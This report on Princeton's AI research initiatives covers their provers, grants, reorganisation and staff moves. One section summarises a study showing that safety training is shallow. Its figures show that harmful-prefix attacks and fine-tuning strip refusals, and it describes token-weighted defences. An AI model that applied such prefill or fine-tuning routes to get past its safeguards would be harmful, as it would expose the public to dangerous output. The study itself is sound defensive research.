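Goedel-Prover-V2 is more useful for studying how provers learn than for proving theorems. It cannot match Claude, and Goedel-Architect is a better choice for anyone who only wants a proof. But researchers can change one stage of Goedel-Prover-V2's training and measure the effect, which outsiders cannot do with Claude. A university can also run the model on its own machines, with no charge per query and no risk that it will change during an experiment. Others have also built on the model. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that uses Goedel-Prover-V2 to attempt a theorem directly and breaks the theorem into parts if that fails.

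### How deep safety training goes

PLI's cluster also supported work on safety, for which Princeton has since set up a separate initiative, AI Alignment and Safety. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that this training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. ICLR (2025), a leading machine learning conference, named it one of three outstanding papers. The researchers listed Princeton and Google DeepMind as their affiliations, not PLI, but acknowledged PLI's cluster and another at the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI funded two of the researchers.

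Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with their base models. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 330 harmful requests. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, although the model had received no safety training. In ordinary text, an apology like that usually leads to a refusal, so a model can look safe after learning only to start its answers this way.

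To see whether safety training takes this shortcut, they fed harmful answers to both versions of each model and measured how much their predictions differed at each position t:

D_t = Σ p_t(v) × log(p_t(v) / q_t(v))

The sum runs over every possible next token v, to which the safety-trained model assigns probability p_t(v) and the base model assigns q_t(v). If the two models assign identical probabilities, D_t is zero. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

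Anything that gets a model past its opening refusal can undo much of the protection. When an answer already contained five tokens of harmful text, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. Ordinary safety training includes almost no examples of recovering from such a start, because people do not write answers that begin by complying and then refuse, and the model itself rarely produces them.

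The researchers therefore wrote such examples for 256 harmful requests. They trained Llama 2 to refuse these requests, half the time from the start and half the time after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and after 40 harmful tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. It fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%, against inputs that a program had optimised to defeat the safety training. The model's win rate on a test of general usefulness dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

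The second remedy protects a model during later fine-tuning, which can remove its safety training even when the new data is harmless. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the new examples. The researchers multiplied the size of that adjustment by a weight:

w_t = 2 / (1 + r_t^β_t)

Here r_t is the token's probability under the model being fine-tuned, divided by its probability under the original. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the fine-tuned model moves away from the original. The constant β_t sets how quickly it shrinks, and was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 at the second position but 0.89 at the tenth. The opening words therefore stay close to the original model's, while the rest of the answer can change.

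After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 88.9% of the requests. With the weights, the rate was 4.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless summaries of conversations raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, but with the weights it rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. However, Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics was lower with the weights, at 37.4% compared with 41.7% without them.

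This could help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company controls the training method. It does not protect an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, since that person can fine-tune it with a different method. The first remedy also gave only limited protection against deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Prateek Mittal, a senior researcher on the project, told Princeton Engineering that deeper safety training was necessary but "not sufficient on its own".

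Others have since worked on the problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the marker that normally opens a model's turn is inserted partway through a harmful answer, the model produces a clear internal signal that the content is harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models.

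### Open models at the end of 2026

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, on 3 December 2026. No Princeton model is among the leaders, although Arora promised in 2024 to lead in open models.

To repeat a model's training, researchers need its data and code as well as its weights. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all three for its Olmo models, but most developers of open-weight models do not. PLI's provers have public code, fine-tuning data and weights, but they started from DeepSeek and Qwen models whose original training data is not public.

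Future Qwen models may not have public weights. In November 2026 Alibaba, which made the models that Goedel-Prover-V2 is built on, launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing its weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

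## From the AI Lab to Data and Intelligent Systems, 2024 to 2026

Princeton reorganised its AI research twice. In autumn 2024, PLI became one of three initiatives in the new Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (the AI Lab). In September 2026, the AI Lab became part of a larger unit, Data and Intelligent Systems (DaIS).

### Several projects instead of one institute

Princeton started several smaller projects, each led by professors from more than one field, whereas Harvard founded a single institute, Kempner, on one very large gift. Rexford gave her reasons in March 2024, when the university quoted her as saying that "any static framing of research in the field will quickly become out-of-date". She also wanted to spare the faculty the "logistical barriers" that usually slow universities down.

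Yvonne Liu, in *Tom Griffiths named director of new interdisciplinary Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence*, called each initiative "the academic equivalent of a start-up". The university expected each one to grow into something larger, merge into an existing unit, become self-sustaining or make way for a different project. These changes are much easier to arrange than closing a department, because the professors who run an initiative already have permanent posts elsewhere in the university.

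The junior researchers carry more of the risk. Princeton University appoints PLI's postdoctoral fellows for one year at a time, and renewal depends on their performance and on "continued funding". A fellow who starts a three-year project has no guarantee of staying long enough to finish it.

Separate projects also duplicate work, because each needs people to run its computers and manage its grants. Olga Troyanskaya, who leads an older initiative on health, said in 2024 that AI research depends on staff, budgets, data and computing, and that "none of them are easy or cheap". The AI Lab gave its initiatives a shared staff, including software engineers, data scientists and administrators who handle grants, events and relations with industry.

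Tom Griffiths became the AI Lab's first director. He is a professor of psychology and computer science, and uses ideas from AI to explain how people solve everyday problems. The associate director was Olga Russakovsky, a computer scientist who works on computer vision and on reducing racial and gender bias in it. They led an executive committee of the heads of the initiatives and representatives of Princeton's other centres with an interest in AI.

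### What the initiatives do

PLI was the AI Lab's initiative for large models. Another initiative, AI for Accelerating Invention (AI²), applies AI to engineering. Mengdi Wang, an electrical engineer who studies generative AI and reinforcement learning, and the computer scientist Ryan Adams led AI² from its launch on 29 August 2024. Princeton University's *Initiative aims to make Princeton a leader in AI accelerated engineering* describes some of the ten talks that engineering professors gave that day.

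Egemen Kolemen works on fusion reactors, which hold extremely hot gas, or plasma, inside a ring-shaped chamber. The plasma is prone to instabilities that can ruin the reaction. His team uses AI to model the plasma's behavior so that the reactor's controls can keep the plasma stable at higher power. Jaime Fernández Fisac builds safety filters for robots. A filter is a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, that monitors the robot and intervenes when it is heading for failure.

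Ellen Zhong presented CryoDRGN, which reconstructs the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from millions of flat microscope images. She developed the first version as a student at MIT, years before AI² existed. The launch talks were therefore examples of the research the initiative was set up to encourage, rather than research it had produced.

The third initiative, Natural and Artificial Minds (NAM), studies human and machine intelligence together. In their podcast *Brains, Black Holes, and Beyond*, Kasera and Kim introduced the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo as two of the people heading it. Leslie builds mathematical models of human thought and tests them against what people do. Lombrozo studies explanation and reasoning, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, still listed her as co-director in June 2026. The podcast also raised the question of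 how the brain runs on so little energy when AI models need so much.

Troyanskaya's initiative, Princeton Precision Health, started in May 2022, more than a year before PLI. It combines genetic, clinical, social and environmental data to study conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. In March 2024 the university listed it with PLI, AI² and NAM as one of its AI initiatives, but by the autumn Liu named only the other three. Liu did not explain the difference, but the March list most likely covered AI initiatives across the university, and the later one only those the AI Lab supported. Precision Health already had its own director and staff, so its absence from the later list does not mean that it had closed.

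### When thinking aloud hurts

Lombrozo and Griffiths both worked on an experiment that shows what psychology can contribute to the study of language models. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2024) studied chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This often helps with mathematics and logic, and companies now train many models to do it without being told. The researchers looked for tasks on which it makes models perform worse. They could not test every possible task, so they chose six on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words.

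One of the six tasks uses strings of letters that follow a made-up grammar, a hidden set of rules about which letters can follow which. People who have seen enough examples can often tell whether a new string fits, even though they can't state the rules. They do worse if they try to work the rules out in words. The researchers generated 100 grammars and asked models 4,400 questions about them, on which guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly but only 64.4% when it reasoned first.

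OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7% on a subset of the questions, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same subset when answering directly. This is the largest gap in the study, but it is weaker evidence than the first comparison because the two models differ in other ways.

Another task was recognising faces. Eyewitnesses who describe a face are often worse at picking it out afterwards, perhaps because a description leaves out the details that distinguish similar faces. The models had to match a picture of a person to one of several lookalikes. All six models tested did worse when they reasoned first. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 97.8% to 94.8%.

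A third task came from Lombrozo's earlier research on people. The learner sorts ten vehicles into two groups and finds out after each guess whether it was right. One feature predicts the group for most but not all of the vehicles. People who have to explain their choices keep looking for a general rule, so they take longer to learn the exceptions. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned.

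On the other three tasks, reasoning did not consistently hurt the models. One of these tasks was to choose an apartment after reading a long list of facts about several. Deliberation can mislead people here because they cannot keep all the facts in mind, but a model has the whole list in its context. The human results were a good guide only when the reason people failed also applied to a model. This limits the method, since researchers have to know why people fail before they can predict whether a model will.

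All the models in the experiment date from 2024, and even among them the loss on the face task ranged from 2 to 14 percentage points. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much the reasoning models of late 2026 lose on these tasks.

### Seed grants, fellowships and outside money

The AI Lab took over PLI's practice of giving professors small grants to start new research. PLI had funded 14 projects early in 2024. The AI Lab invited proposals from across the campus by 31 October that year and funded 18 more projects in March 2026, according to *Princeton AI Lab Awards 18 Seed Grants for Cross-Disciplinary Research* (Cummings, 2026). Cummings, who was writing for a company that sells software for grant applications, noted that the AI Lab had not fully disclosed the amounts. She said such grants are meant to produce early results that strengthen applications for federal money. The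 seed fund also paid for part of Goedel-Prover-V2, one of PLI's larger projects, so the money did not go only to newcomers.

The AI Lab also had its own postdoctoral programme, through which each of the initiatives could recruit. Princeton University's *AI Postdoctoral Research Fellow* advertised a NAM position studying natural and artificial minds "in parallel". Under a separate programme, described in Princeton University's *AI Policy Fellow*, fellows were to spend a year from the second half of 2025 in a federal or state agency. Possible hosts included the US government's AI Safety Institute. The fellows would give agencies technical advice, which is close to the service Arora had said universities could offer.

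By 2026 the AI Lab's interests extended well into the humanities. In Princeton University's *AI and the humanities* (2026), Griffiths said the goal was to support research "across the Princeton campus". One of the scholars it describes, Paul Vierthaler, began by using machine learning to sort library records of premodern Chinese books, to find out whether unreliable accounts of historical events had become more or less popular over time. He now trains small language models on the texts themselves and uses machine learning to suggest who wrote anonymous works.

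Griffiths was looking for outside money when the AI Lab opened. The grants with published details went mainly to individual professors for their own projects. The largest was $1,045,620 from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. It went to a project under Narasimhan to build a benchmark for language agents in software engineering. The foundation had asked for tests of agents on "consequential real-world tasks" because it wanted to know early whether agents were becoming capable of dangerous things.

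Narasimhan also received an award of undisclosed size from the Science of Trustworthy AI programme of Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Schmidt Sciences' *Karthik Narasimhan* describes a plan to measure how reliable and consistent software agents are, and in particular to find potentially catastrophic failures. Reliability needs a separate test because SWE-bench counts how many tasks an agent solves, and an agent that scores well could still delete a customer's database once in a thousand runs. The project takes its approach from ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools so that an agent's mistakes do no real harm.

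A second grant from Open Philanthropy, $500,000 over four years, supported Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, two of Elad Hazan's graduate students, while they explored moving from optimisation algorithms to AI alignment. Mercer Times' *Princeton professors receive grants for projects linking artificial intelligence with humanities research* reports that Schmidt Sciences chose 23 teams worldwide, including Meredith Martin's and Peter Henderson's, for a programme on AI and the humanities.

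The two Open Philanthropy grants total about $1.5 million, compared with the $10 million computing budget that Arora announced at PLI's launch. Much other support has no published amount. Danqi Chen thanks the National Science Foundation, the Sloan Foundation and nine technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, for supporting her group's research. This money helps the initiatives by paying for their members' students and experiments, but it does not pay for the shared staff or the cluster. If a professor moves to another university, the grant may move too.

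### Moves to and from companies

Companies also recruit the people the grants support. Chen, PLI's associate director, spent the 2025–26 academic year on the technical staff of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She has kept her professorship and her post at PLI. Narasimhan was head of research at Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, from 2023 to 2025, and is also still a professor at Princeton.

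Chen and Narasimhan both continued their university research while working for companies. SWE-agent came out while Narasimhan was at Sierra, and Chen co-authored Goedel-Architect in 2026. Working in industry also gave Narasimhan research problems. He counts TAU-bench among his main results. It tests whether agents can handle tasks such as customer support, which is Sierra's line of business. The drawback for Princeton is that a professor with a job elsewhere has less time for students and for running an initiative.

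Junior researchers are less likely to come back. Chen's lab page lists six people who have finished PhDs with her since 2024, and all six now work at companies. Two of them, Tianyu Gao at Meta and Mengzhou Xia at OpenAI, are also due to become assistant professors. Of the six former PLI postdocs on the page, four are at companies and two are professors, at Cornell and the University of Alberta. One of her current PhD students is on leave at Anthropic.

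Several of them did the research that made PLI well known. Xia was first author of Sheared LLaMA, and Yong Lin was first author of both Goedel-Prover papers. Lin left for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and has since moved to Meta. Alexander Wettig, who helped create SWE-bench, now works at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

This list could be read as a loss, because ten of the twelve people are at companies, where they may not be free to publish what they learn, and the university has to keep training replacements. PLI set out to keep expertise in the open, and much of it has gone to the firms that Arora wanted universities to be independent of.

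But PhDs and postdoctoral posts are meant to end, and training people is one of a university's main jobs. Two of the twelve are professors, and two more have accepted faculty posts. The page also lists 22 undergraduates and master's students. Fourteen went on to PhDs, two to master's degrees and only six straight to companies. Their papers and code stayed public after they left.

The numbers cover only one group, in a field where companies were hiring especially heavily, so they cannot be generalized to all of PLI. They also do not measure PLI's effect, since Chen was training language-model researchers before PLI existed, and some people in the group might have joined the same companies without it. PLI's clearest contribution is the postdoctoral posts it created.

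### Data and Intelligent Systems

News of the next reorganisation came out in the summer of 2026. On 13 July, The Daily Princetonian's *New data and AI unit quietly absorbs five research units* (2026) reported that Edward Freeland, the university's survey research director, had lost his job in the change. Some faculty members complained that there had been little openness or consultation. Rexford had wanted to move without the usual barriers, but some of those barriers exist to give people advance notice of a change and a chance to object.

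Princeton University formally announced DaIS on 1 September. Griffiths directs it jointly with Arthur Spirling, a professor of politics. Its two halves are Princeton AI, which grew out of the AI Lab, and Princeton Statistics and Data Science, which grew out of the Center for Statistics and Machine Learning. Griffiths had directed that center before he took over the AI Lab.

PLI, AI² and NAM continue within Princeton AI. The other half includes the Princeton Institute for Computational Science and Engineering, now under the mechanical engineer Luigi Martinelli, and the Data-Driven Social Science Initiative. It also runs an undergraduate minor and a graduate certificate in statistics and machine learning, and provides the services of the former Survey Research Center. The institute, the initiative, the survey center, the AI Lab and the Center for Statistics and Machine Learning are probably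 the five older bodies that the student newspaper counted.

Spirling described data science as an equal partner to AI in the new unit. There is a practical case for joining them. A political scientist who wants to classify a million speeches may need a language model, a statistician to estimate its error rate and an engineer to run it on the cluster. Until 2026 those people could belong to three different centres. However, a large unit could become as slow as the structures Rexford had tried to avoid. Griffiths called the new structure "nimble", the same word the university had used for PLI and its sister projects in 2024.

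The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton considers AI and data science-focused ‘evolution’ for ORFE department, specifics unclear* (2026) reported in September that a new faculty committee was considering how to strengthen AI and data science. The committee's work could also change the degree in operations research and financial engineering, which already relies heavily on statistics and optimisation.

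The university also said that DaIS would launch two initiatives in autumn 2026. Hazan was to lead one of them, AI Alignment and Safety. In 2024 he had listed questions that interested him, including how to stop language models from helping "bad actors" and how to detect a model that seeks power. Princeton University's *Princeton AI Alignment and Safety and Seminar* lists Hazan, Chen, Henderson and Mittal among the organisers of a talk series that was running by early 2024. Mittal was later a senior researcher on the study of shallow safety training.

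Hazan also heads Google DeepMind Princeton, which matters more for a safety initiative than for most research. He knows how a leading company builds its models, which is hard to learn from outside. But an independent safety group would want to test Google's models, among others, and outsiders may doubt a favourable result from a group whose leader works for Google. They could check the result if the group published its tests and the models' answers.

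Janet Vertesi and Matt Jones were to lead the other new initiative, Princeton Societal AI. Vertesi is a sociologist who has studied how NASA's teams work with robotic spacecraft, and Jones is a historian who co-wrote a history of data. Vertesi described a research team of humanists, social scientists and computer scientists from several departments.

The AI Lab had started hiring in this area before the announcement. In May 2026, the Center for Digital Humanities' *Applications open for AI Postdoctoral Research Fellows* (2026) offered a $100,000 salary for research on "societal AI", with access to the AI Lab's GPU cluster. The positions were for people who study AI as a "cultural technology", including its effects on literature, music, film and the visual arts. Applicants needed experience in both computational humanities and more traditional ways of interpreting culture.
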